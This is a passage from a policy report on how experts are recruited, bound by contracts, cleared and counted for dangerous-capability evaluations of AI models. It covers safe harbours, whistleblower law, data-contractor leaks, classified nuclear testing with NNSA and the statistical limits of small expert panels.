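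Researchers who sign no NDA are still bound by the terms of service they accept to use a public model, which often forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that researchers acting in good faith risk losing their accounts or being sued. They asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules on disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical one). Independent reviewers, such as universities, could help decide who qualifies, so that companies would not be choosing their own critics. In 2025 Longpre and other researchers also proposed standard flaw reports and a centre that would pass them to every affected developer.

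A safe harbour would give researchers an alternative to signing an NDA, though it would not release them from one they had already signed. A biologist who wants to test a model's safeguards can now either join OpenAI's bounty and agree not to discuss her findings, or test the model on her own and risk losing her account. With a safe harbour, she could report a flaw to the company, wait for a fix, and then publish a careful description of the flaw.

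Some content from hazardous evaluations has to stay confidential whoever finds it. A researcher working alone with a successful jailbreak may have dangerous answers on her own laptop, and nobody will have vetted her or checked how she stores them. UK AISI summarises a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold CBRN and cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks. Withholding this material prevents misuse and keeps the test questions out of models' training data. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and the contexts to which the results apply. They can do all of this without revealing a dangerous answer. The case for selective disclosure therefore supports withholding tasks but gives little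 reason to withhold scores or conclusions.

AI companies have their own channel for sharing the withheld part. All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities, including those related to CBRN weapons. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only member firms have access. The Forum's *Progress Update* announces plans to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other AI companies, so a university researcher would still need another route.

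Companies can also argue that without a strong NDA they would give testers less access. METR agrees that developers need to be able to share technical details in confidence, and considers it reasonable for them to check reports for trade secrets. Its 2026 risk report is evidence against the stronger claim that companies can give deep access only if they can veto the conclusions. In that project, METR had both more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its previous evaluations. However, the companies could leave the project silently, and the four that volunteered may not represent the rest of the industry.

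### Reporting a danger

A tester who sees something alarming may want to warn a regulator without telling the public. OpenAI's excerpts allow disclosures "required by law or court order", but the tester must try to limit them and let the other party take part in the proceeding. The law does not usually require a private tester to volunteer a warning, so this exception would not help her much.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of the largest models to make or enforce a contract that stops certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, such as a model's expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. These employees can report to the state's attorney general,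 a federal authority, or someone inside the company who can investigate, and the company may not retaliate. The biggest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A virologist who grades answers for a contractor probably has no protection under it because she is not the developer's employee, even though she may know more about the danger than anyone the act covers.

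Federal law gives some protection to experts who report wrongdoing. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals, including contractors, from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An employer that omits notice of this protection from its confidentiality agreements loses the right to some damages. But a model that gives dangerous advice may not violate any law, and it is less certain that the Act defeats a claim for breach of contract. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule also forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, such as a company misleading investors about a model's safety.

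The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would fill much of the gap. It would protect contractors as well as employees, cover reports of substantial dangers even when no existing law has been broken, and prevent employers from using a contract to waive these rights. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

British law voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, and it defines "worker" broadly enough to include some contractors. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers self-employed people, but only when they report breaches of EU law in listed fields.

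An organiser can write an exception for warnings to the authorities into the agreement without waiting for legislation, because a contract can grant rights that no statute does. The exception should let testers contact them without telling the company first. Under it, testers should describe the type of danger but withhold technical details until the official offers a secure way to receive them, because sending a dangerous protocol insecurely would also be a leak.

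### Leaks at data contractors

Contracts bind only the people who sign them, and two recent leaks happened at companies that supply experts and data to AI developers. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had been managing projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* counts 85 documents with thousands of pages, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's work. Some files were marked confidential, and outsiders could edit some of them. The published accounts describe commercial training material and do not report any CBRN tasks. The leak did not require any contractor to break an agreement, because the company had left the files open.

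Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies, confirmed a breach in 2026 that may have exposed sensitive company and user data, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, open-source software that many companies use. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and that a class action involving more than 40,000 people followed. By late April, Bindley (2026) counted at least seven class actions in the *Wall Street Journal*.

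This leak matters more for hazardous evaluations because Mercor was one of the firms that recruited participants for Anthropic's trials of bioweapons planning. It is unclear from published accounts whether the attackers took any records of that work. A hostile buyer could use even a list of the participants to find people to approach.

The seller was allegedly asking $1 million for nonexclusive use of the data, which would leave the seller free to keep selling copies to others, according to ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. The article also notes that Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Mercor can sue anyone who broke a contract and prosecutors can charge the thieves, but neither can retrieve the copies.

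Testing organisations are targets as well. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models. In May, it saw others probe its systems and try, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. It described both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

An organiser should decide what to store before deciding what people must promise. If hazardous answers never leave a machine at the test site, a break-in at the recruiter can't expose them. It is also worth agreeing in advance who will warn the participants if there is a leak, who will judge whether the material is dangerous enough to report to the government, and which tasks the evaluators will have to retire.

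### Terms for one grader

Suppose Ruth Halvorsen, a retired virologist in Sacramento, agrees to grade 200 written answers for a university study of an unreleased model, paid for by the model's developer. A lawyer would have to turn the following terms into a contract that works in California.

1. **Parties.** Halvorsen, the university and the developer all sign. The university and the developer promise to protect her personal records and to tell her within three days if they lose them.
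2. **What she keeps secret.** She does not disclose the tasks, the marking scheme, anyone's answers, the model's output, or methods of evading its safeguards. Until release, she also keeps the developer's name and plans secret.
3. **What she may say.** After release she may say that she graded for the study, what she was paid, whether she thought the grading was sound, and how capable she found the model in general terms.
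4. **Her own knowledge.** She attaches a list of her earlier work, which remains hers to use.
5. **Duration.** The duty to protect the developer's business information ends at release or after one year, whichever comes first. The duty to protect hazardous material has no fixed end, but she can ask two independent biosecurity specialists to review it every three years.
6. **Files.** She works only on the university's computer and keeps no copies. The university keeps one encrypted copy for three years and then destroys it.
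7. **Publication.** She sends the university any draft about the study. Within 21 days a specialist may require her to remove material listed in term 2, with written reasons, and the independent specialists settle any dispute. She may state that she made cuts.
8. **Warnings.** She may report a danger or a suspected crime to a government authority or her own lawyer without telling anyone else first. The contract includes the notice of immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act.
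9. **Breach.** If she reports an accidental disclosure within a day, she loses access at most. For a deliberate disclosure of hazardous material, she also loses her unpaid fee, and the university can seek a court order against her.

The developer will probably object most to term 7, because that term gives it no veto. The university could let the developer send comments on factual errors within the same 21 days, and Halvorsen would be free to disregard them. If the developer still insists on approving the text, the university can refuse the money, or accept it and print the approval clause at the top of the report.

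## Testing nuclear and radiological risks with cleared government scientists

Organisers use background checks and contracts to control access to their own material, but neither gives anyone access to government secrets. This hardly matters for most questions in biology and chemistry, which specialists can write and grade from published science. But the people who can confirm an answer about nuclear weapon design work or have worked for governments, and they are not allowed to share that information with a company whose staff lack security clearance.

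### What OpenAI could test by itself

OpenAI tested its reasoning model o1 for nuclear and radiological risks. In the *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report that accompanied the model, the company said it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information that US law makes secret from the start. It acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess "certain steps in the weapons development process" and that a comprehensive test would require the Department of Energy.

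A senior member of OpenAI's national security team found nine experts in radiological and nuclear subjects and screened them for relevant experience in industry and government. OpenAI mentions no check of criminal records or affiliations. The experts studied the company's four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and took a 20-question quiz to confirm they understood them. They then held 42 open-ended conversations with a helpful-only version of o1 and rated how much each conversation would help someone make a weapon.

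OpenAI sent the four conversations first rated High to more experts, who lowered all four ratings. The final ratings were 32 Low and 10 Medium. The released version of o1 refused all the prompts rated Medium or High, and OpenAI rated the model's overall nuclear and radiological risk as Low.

This review could correct only false alarms. OpenAI does not describe a second review of conversations that an expert had wrongly rated Low. Experts who work only from public sources could easily make that mistake, because they might not recognise that an unfamiliar claim was correct.

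OpenAI also used two multiple-choice tests, one with 222 questions on nuclear engineering and nonproliferation and the other with 87 harder questions that drew on practical experience. The released o1 got 70% of the harder set right, but OpenAI gave no expert baseline for comparison. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT, wrote the questions for both sets, so any gap in his knowledge or judgement could affect all 309.

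Hiring former weapons scientists would not have solved the problem. Their duty of secrecy lasts for life, and even a rating can give information away. If a retired designer rated an answer High because he recognised it, OpenAI would learn that the answer was close to the truth. The Department of Energy tells people with clearances not to comment on the accuracy of public claims about classified subjects. A conscientious former designer would therefore have to grade as if he knew only published information, which is hard to do and impossible for anyone else to check.

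### How clearances work

The table lists the clearances that matter most for testing nuclear risks. The American processing times are rough averages for 2024 and 2025. The others are official targets, which the British government missed for long periods after 2021.

| Clearance | Who grants it | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | US agencies | Information up to Secret | Several months |
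| Top Secret | US agencies | Information up to Top Secret | About eight months |
| L | US Department of Energy | Information up to Secret, but Restricted Data only up to Confidential, the lowest level | As for Secret |
| Q | US Department of Energy | Information up to Top Secret, including Restricted Data | As for Top Secret |
| SC (Security Check) | UK government | Regular access to Secret, occasional supervised access to Top Secret | 25 working days |
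| DV (Developed Vetting) | UK government | Regular access to Top Secret | 95 working days |

An American applicant fills in a long form about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some kinds of mental health care, mostly over the past seven or ten years. Investigators check the answers against government, police and credit records for every level of clearance. For Top Secret and Q, they also interview the applicant, neighbours, colleagues and often former spouses. British officials check criminal, security and credit records for SC. For DV, they also review the applicant's finances in detail, interview referees and hold a long interview with the applicant.

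Officials deciding on a clearance weigh a person's record under 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, money and carelessness with protected information. The FBI, by contrast, applies a fixed list of disqualifying facts to laboratory workers who handle dangerous pathogens. For a clearance, a ten-year-old drug offence may not matter, but lying about it on the form often does. The US government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years and now relies mainly on continuous, automatic record checks. These will detect an arrest or a bankruptcy, but probably not what someone writes to a colleague.

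People can't apply for a security clearance on their own. In the United States, a federal agency or government-approved contractor must sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified information. An AI company with no classified contract therefore can't sponsor its own nuclear engineer. Normally only US citizens are eligible, but the government sometimes gives non-citizens with rare skills limited access to information classified up to Secret. Britain also requires a sponsor, and usually expects five years' UK residence for Security Check (SC) clearance and ten for Developed Vetting (DV).

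The waiting times are long compared with the weeks developers usually allow for testing before a release, so a company that decides in October to test a model due out in December has to find people who already hold the right clearance.

Even scientists with the right clearance can see information only if the person who controls it decides that they need it for their work. An engineer with a Q clearance who works on reactor fuel at a weapons laboratory, for example, can't read warhead designs out of interest. The Department of Energy also divides nuclear weapons data into "Sigma" categories, each with its own authorisation. Sigma 20 covers improvised nuclear devices, which a terrorist group might try to build. The fuel engineer could not grade a model's answers on that subject without Sigma 20 authorisation. An organiser who counts people with Q clearances would therefore overestimate how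 many can grade those answers.

A clearance is also not evidence of expertise, since guards and cleaners at weapons laboratories hold clearances too. It normally ends with the job that required it, so a recently retired weapons designer, who may know more than anyone still employed, would need a new sponsor before seeing a classified test.

### Claude in a top secret environment

Anthropic avoided some of these limits by sending its model to the government's scientists. In April 2024 it began working with NNSA, the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* gave the first public account that November. NNSA staff tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top secret environment. It prepared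 Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, which runs data centres, disconnected from the public internet, for US intelligence agencies.

If the tests had run on Anthropic's ordinary servers, the company would have stored every question testers typed, and engineers without clearances might have read them. A weapons scientist's question can be secret even if the model answers it badly, because the wording may show what the scientist thinks is important. If a question or answer contained classified information, the government would have had to find and clean every machine that held a copy. In a top secret environment, the conversations can stay with the government, but Anthropic had to trust the government and Amazon with a working copy of its model.

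In the pilot, NNSA's scientists chose what to ask and judged the answers, and Anthropic did not need to see the tests. Anthropic did not disclose the findings. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company said that it does not publish results from this work and that NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance.

According to Anthropic, after about a year of red teaming, NNSA gave the company a curated list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with Anthropic's team. An indicator can describe a suspicious conversation without giving the correct answer to any question in it. The choice of indicators might still hint at what weapons scientists worry about, which is a good reason for Anthropic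 not to publish them.

### Testing the classifier

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones. NNSA couldn't release classified examples for testing it, and Anthropic wanted to protect the privacy of its users' conversations, so they used invented conversations. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic generated more from them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the set through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. The company then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

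In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the classifier had labelled the remaining 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

Anthropic did not say how many prompts were benign, but the number can be estimated from its error rates. The classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, so its overall error rate of 3.8% came entirely from missing 5.2% of the concerning ones. Concerning prompts therefore made up about 73% of the total (3.8 ÷ 5.2). Of some 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of these. Only about 80 were benign.

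Eighty prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have a 5% chance of making no errors on 80 of them. Suppose, for illustration, that people hold 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 worrying ones. The classifier would catch about 95 of the worrying ones in both of the following cases.

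| True rate of false alarms | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are worrying |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 3,700 | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |

Anthropic's test can't tell these two situations apart, and the difference matters to whoever has to read the flagged conversations.

The test prompts probably made the classifier look better than it is. Anthropic based them on NNSA's examples, and NNSA also wrote the indicators behind the classifier, so the test partly measured how well the classifier matched NNSA's own criteria. If Anthropic also calculated the published figures from prompts it had used to adjust the classifier, those figures would overstate how well the classifier handles new prompts. The company did not say whether it reserved unused prompts for the final test.

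Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, where it produced some false alarms. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing events. Anthropic's system for summarising several flagged conversations together correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the results on invented prompts, because the red teamers weren't trying to suit or beat the classifier. But their prompts were deliberately concerning, and Anthropic did not say how many the classifier missed.

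The classifier measures what users ask about, so people outside the project can't infer from its figures what Claude knows. NNSA tested Claude's knowledge separately, but the public does not know how many scientists took part, how long they spent, whether Claude's safeguards were on, or whether Claude ever produced something that worried them. Anthropic's decision to build a classifier doesn't show that the scientists were worried, because a cautious company might have built one anyway.

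Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid. If NNSA announced that one model had passed and then said nothing about the next, people would draw conclusions from the silence. But it could publish the number of testers, their hours and the exact model version for every test, whatever the result, without helping anyone build a weapon.

### After the dispute with the administration

On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Associated Press, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The Pentagon had wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but the company had refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Agencies had six months to phase out the technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the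 Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

The six months ran out in late August, but as of early October 2026, neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the nuclear testing continues. The order could be read as covering the testing or not, because scientists who test a model for dangers have to run it on government systems but don't rely on it to do the government's work.

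Other classified cooperation went on during the dispute. In June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the company's Mythos model on highly sensitive government computer systems, where it found weaknesses within hours. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) adds that the model may not have been able to exploit them in that time. This was a cybersecurity test under a separate Anthropic project, so it is only weak evidence about NNSA's work.

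The same month, the administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers, so a test that depended on either would have stopped for American participants too. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that the government lifted the restrictions after some weeks, but an organiser who relies on one company's model should plan for such an interruption.

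Anthropic's 2026 system cards do not show whether the nuclear work continues. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a separate heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in its chapter on the release decision. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, lists tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, but none on nuclear risks. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of fields in which Fable has extra safeguards. A summary can leave out a test that took place, and Anthropic's policy is not to publish NNSA's results.

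OpenAI's system cards mainly follow the list of dangers in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories it tracks for every major model to a list of subjects for further research. A 2026 card may therefore lack a nuclear section like the one in o1's card. Google's framework has a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so readers can't tell just from a report that a model is below it whether anyone tested nuclear questions, or who did.

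### CAISI, the TRAINS Taskforce and British testers

Developers can also reach cleared scientists through CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which added to earlier partnerships it had renegotiated. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards.

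The agreements "support testing in classified environments", which removes a legal and practical obstacle but doesn't show that any classified testing has happened under them. NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations were classified or how many dealt with nuclear questions.

CAISI has no weapons laboratories of its own, but it can draw on the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The Commerce Department set up the taskforce in November 2024 with experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and several national laboratories. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may take part in tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. This would let CAISI deal with the company and its model while a laboratory scientist with a Q clearance judges the model's answers. A developer would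 then need one agreement rather than one with each agency.

The taskforce could also help with the need-to-know rule. A developer can't find out which laboratory employees are authorised for a particular Sigma category, and probably shouldn't try. The Department of Energy has that information and can choose the graders without telling the company their names.

In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, was also taking a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. The programme follows an executive order of June 2026, which is mainly about cybersecurity and gives the government up to a month to examine a model before its release. A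 month is far too short to clear new testers, so the government will have to use people it has already cleared. Meanwhile, CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its findings, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so it can sponsor its own staff for clearances. According to its job advertisements, it requires the government's baseline checks, strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check, and requires further vetting for some posts. In February 2025 the government announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, on the security risks of AI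 models.

Dstl is well known for its work on defence against chemical and biological weapons, but Britain's warhead designers work at the Atomic Weapons Establishment. UK AISI has published much more about chemistry and biology than about nuclear risks. A joint British and American test on weapon design would have to comply with the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, so security clearance alone would not allow scientists from the two countries to share information.

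### Testing the security of nuclear sites instead

The Frontier Model Forum has tried to study nuclear risk without any classified information. In 2025 it held workshops for specialists in AI and nuclear security with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research institute. The specialists thought it difficult to make progress on weapons development without extensive expertise and access to highly classified information. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* says that research can avoid this problem by focusing on an earlier step, the protection of civilian nuclear sites and materials.

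The specialists named the theft of material usable in a nuclear device and sabotage that releases a large amount of radiation as the most severe outcomes. They worried most about general abilities, such as combining scattered public information about a site, planning a complex operation, or deceiving the people who work there. An evaluator could test much of this with experts in physical security and cybersecurity, few of whom would need to know anything about weapon design.

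The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that much of the critical information about security procedures, weaknesses and threat scenarios at nuclear sites is sensitive or classified. It says developers without realistic information will struggle to design tests or decide what result should count as dangerous.

In the United States, some of this information belongs to a legal category called Safeguards Information, which covers the detailed security plans of civilian nuclear plants. It is not classified, so nobody needs a clearance to read it. A reader does need a reason to know it, an FBI criminal history check and a wider background check for trustworthiness. A plant operator can arrange these checks for its own staff and contractors. An AI company with no connection to a plant still needs someone inside the system to vouch for it, much as it would for a clearance.

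Evaluators could use an invented site as a proxy for a real one. Courses on protecting nuclear facilities already use fictional plants, with staff, fences and shift patterns, so that students can discuss weaknesses without exposing those of a real plant. Experienced security managers could judge whether a model found the invented site's weak points faster than a person with only the internet. This would test planning, but not whether a model can work out a real plant's weaknesses from public records, which is the first ability the Forum lists and would be the riskiest to test.

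The Forum also says that strengthening nuclear sites may do more good than testing what models know, because it considers access to nuclear material the main obstacle for an attacker. Much of the dangerous knowledge about sabotage applies to any critical infrastructure, so a company's cybersecurity tests may already cover part of the risk.

### Rules for a test without government help

A developer without a government partner or cleared staff can still run a limited test, as OpenAI did with o1. The developer could accidentally collect secrets, but some simple rules reduce that risk.

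The developer should give both question writers and testers written instructions that exclude weapon design, because a red teamer with no set task may otherwise start testing it. The developer should also ask graders to cite a published source for every rating. A former government scientist who knows that an answer is correct but can't cite a public source leaves the rating blank. The developer must not ask why, and it should tell all graders to leave ratings blank when they lack time or interest as well, so that no one can infer the reason for a blank.

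Someone who has held a clearance should also be able to stop a session without giving a reason. The developer would then disconnect the machine, leave the files alone and phone the Department of Energy. Emailing the transcript to ask whether it is classified would copy its contents to every server that handles the email. Developers should report how many ratings were left blank and how many sessions ended early, because a test with 40 blank ratings out of 100 is much less informative than one with two.

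These rules reduce accuracy because they discard the judgements of the best-informed people where those judgements matter most. The report should present the result as OpenAI did, as a finding about public information.

### Whether chatbots add to nuclear risk

Some critics think this effort addresses a danger that doesn't exist. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has a background in nuclear safety. She called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater", according to the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

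The classifier might still be useful for spotting people who seem to want a weapon, since someone who asks Claude for a bomb design is worth noticing even if Claude's answer would be nonsense. Khlaaf's argument is stronger against the idea that the classifier protects secrets, because a model can't reveal information it doesn't have.

Her premise about training data is also less safe than it sounds, because people have worked out nuclear secrets from public science before. Between 1964 and 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, had young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Specialists judged the final design credible. The laboratory treated the physicists' writing as classified even though they had used nothing secret. A model trained on the same published science, and able to reason about it, might in principle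 do something similar.

The Livermore experiment complicates both sides' arguments, though. If two or three people could design a weapon with a 1960s library, then a lack of design knowledge was probably not what stopped most groups from building one, and a chatbot that supplies it changes little. The Forum's view that material is the main obstacle supports this. A model would matter most to a group that had material, or a realistic way to get it, but lacked good physicists. Intelligence agencies would have to estimate how many such groups exist.

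The disagreement therefore depends partly on what Claude and other models can produce, and NNSA's scientists are among the few people who have tested that knowing the right answers. Their published contribution is a classifier. Critics can't check whether the testing found anything, and Anthropic can't use the results to answer them. NNSA might be able to help without describing any answers, by reporting the number of test scenarios in which a model gave more help than a good technical library would have. That number would still need a classification review before anyone outside could see it.

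## What a smaller pool of experts does to the results

The law keeps the pool of nuclear testers small. In biology and chemistry, organisers usually shrink the pool themselves by adding conditions that each look modest. Each condition removes a share of the remaining experts, so together they can reduce a large group to a very small one. The people who remain may differ from those who dropped out.

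### How the conditions multiply

Suppose 1,000 people in a country have the expertise for a biology test. In this invented example, 60% meet the nationality rule, 70% of those sign the nondisclosure agreement, 95% of the signers pass the background check, and 20% of those who pass can come to the test site. That leaves about 80 people (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.2).

| Condition | People left after it | Final group if the organiser dropped only this condition |
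|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 600 | 133 |
| Agreement | 420 | 114 |
| Background check | 399 | 84 |
| Attendance in person | 80 | 399 |

The attendance condition shrinks the pool most. An organiser who kept it and dropped the other three conditions would still have only 200 people. The background check excludes four people, so relaxing it would add few.

Attendance is also the condition that the organiser can ease by spending money. It can pay for travel, hire a supervised room at a second university, or let people work from home on non-sensitive tasks. If this raised attendance from 20% to 40%, the pool would double from 80 to 160, a larger gain than from dropping the nationality rule. Limiting the nationality rule to controlled tasks would also help, as would a narrower agreement. If 85% of people signed instead of 70%, the pool would be about 97.

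These gains assume that newly admitted people would be as likely to attend as the others. If many of the foreign experts live abroad, for example, fewer than 20% of them could attend, and dropping the nationality rule would add fewer than 53 people.

The organiser can't put all 80 experts into one test, because some have to write or grade the tasks. Developers often allow only a few weeks for testing, and if one expert in four is free then, only 20 are available. A narrow speciality also starts with far fewer than 1,000 people. If 60 people in the country work on the relevant family of viruses, the same conditions that cut 1,000 people to 80 leave about five.

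### What a small trial can detect

A trial's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. They measure the effect in standard deviations, which describe how much people's scores vary. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest effect that a trial with *n* people per group can detect with 80% power is about

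2.49 × √(2/*n*)

The 2.49 is the sum of 1.645, which guards against false alarms, and 0.842, which guards against missing a real effect.

In 2024, OpenAI used 25 people per group, partly to limit exposure. The smallest effect detectable with groups of that size is 0.70 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect that large means the typical person with AI outscores 76% of the people without it. With an effect of 0.3, the typical person with AI outscores 62% of them, which could still matter if many people had the model. Detecting that smaller effect would take about 138 people per group. A Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons would raise the smallest detectable effect with 25 people per group to 0.97.

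A trial that enrolled all 80 people in the hypothetical pool could detect an effect as small as 0.56. If nobody had to attend in person, 399 people would be available, and a trial that enrolled all of them could detect an effect as small as 0.25.

A small trial that finds no difference is therefore weak reassurance. If two groups of 25 had the same average score, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference would still run from −0.55 to +0.55 standard deviations.

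### What it means to beat the experts

Many reports compare a model with individual experts instead of running a trial with two groups. If a model beats nine of ten experts, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of all such experts it would beat runs from about 60% to 98%. If it beats 90 of 100, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%.

Danger thresholds can depend on even fewer people. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an OpenAI test with 52 questions on laboratory protocols and a baseline of 12 independent experts with PhDs. OpenAI set the warning level at the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, so the two or three highest scorers largely determine it. Even if the 12 were a random sample, there would be a 7% chance (0.8 to the twelfth power) that none of them were in the top fifth of their field. The threshold would then be too low, and OpenAI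 would raise the alarm too early.

When a panel is small, a slight difference in score can move a model many percentiles. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on three biology tasks that involve writing code, with baselines from 12, 13 and 9 experts. On a DNA design task, one model scored 0.75 out of 1, which put it at the 58th percentile of the experts, while another scored 0.76 and was at the 92nd.

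The published averages and percentiles imply that seven of the 12 experts scored about zero on that task, four scored 0.75 and one got full marks. All eight models beat the median expert, which on this task apparently means only that they scored above zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the coding format may have lowered the experts' scores, since a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. They required two years of programming experience but still found coding errors.

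### Panel sizes in 2025 and 2026

Most expert panels in published biology tests have about a dozen people. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) also compared AI agents with experts on protein design. Anthropic gives its numbers in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Test | People | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 12, 13 and 9 experts, depending on the task | Up to five hours and $200 per task |
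| Cai and colleagues | 11 experts | Remote, up to seven hours over three tasks |
| OpenAI's protocol questions | 12 experts | PhD and at least a year in a laboratory |
| Anthropic, virology trial | 12 biologists with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6, 6 with only the internet | 16 hours each |
| Anthropic, earlier virology trial | 10 biologists with Opus 4.5, 11 without it | 16 hours each |
| Anthropic, scenario trial | 10 biologists | Up to 16 hours each |
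| Anthropic, red teaming | More than a dozen biology experts, two chemistry experts | Helpful-only model |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, planning trial | 10 novices per model | Two outside experts helped write the marking scheme, and one expert graded |

No developer appears to have published the size of a nuclear panel in these two years, and neither does NNSA.

A benchmark's expert panel can also be much larger than the number of people who answered each question. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for example, matches its questions to each virologist's sub-area. Epoch AI's mid-2025 analysis, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reports that the virologists averaged 22.1% with internet access. Several companies now use that score as their baseline, so an error in it would affect all their reports.

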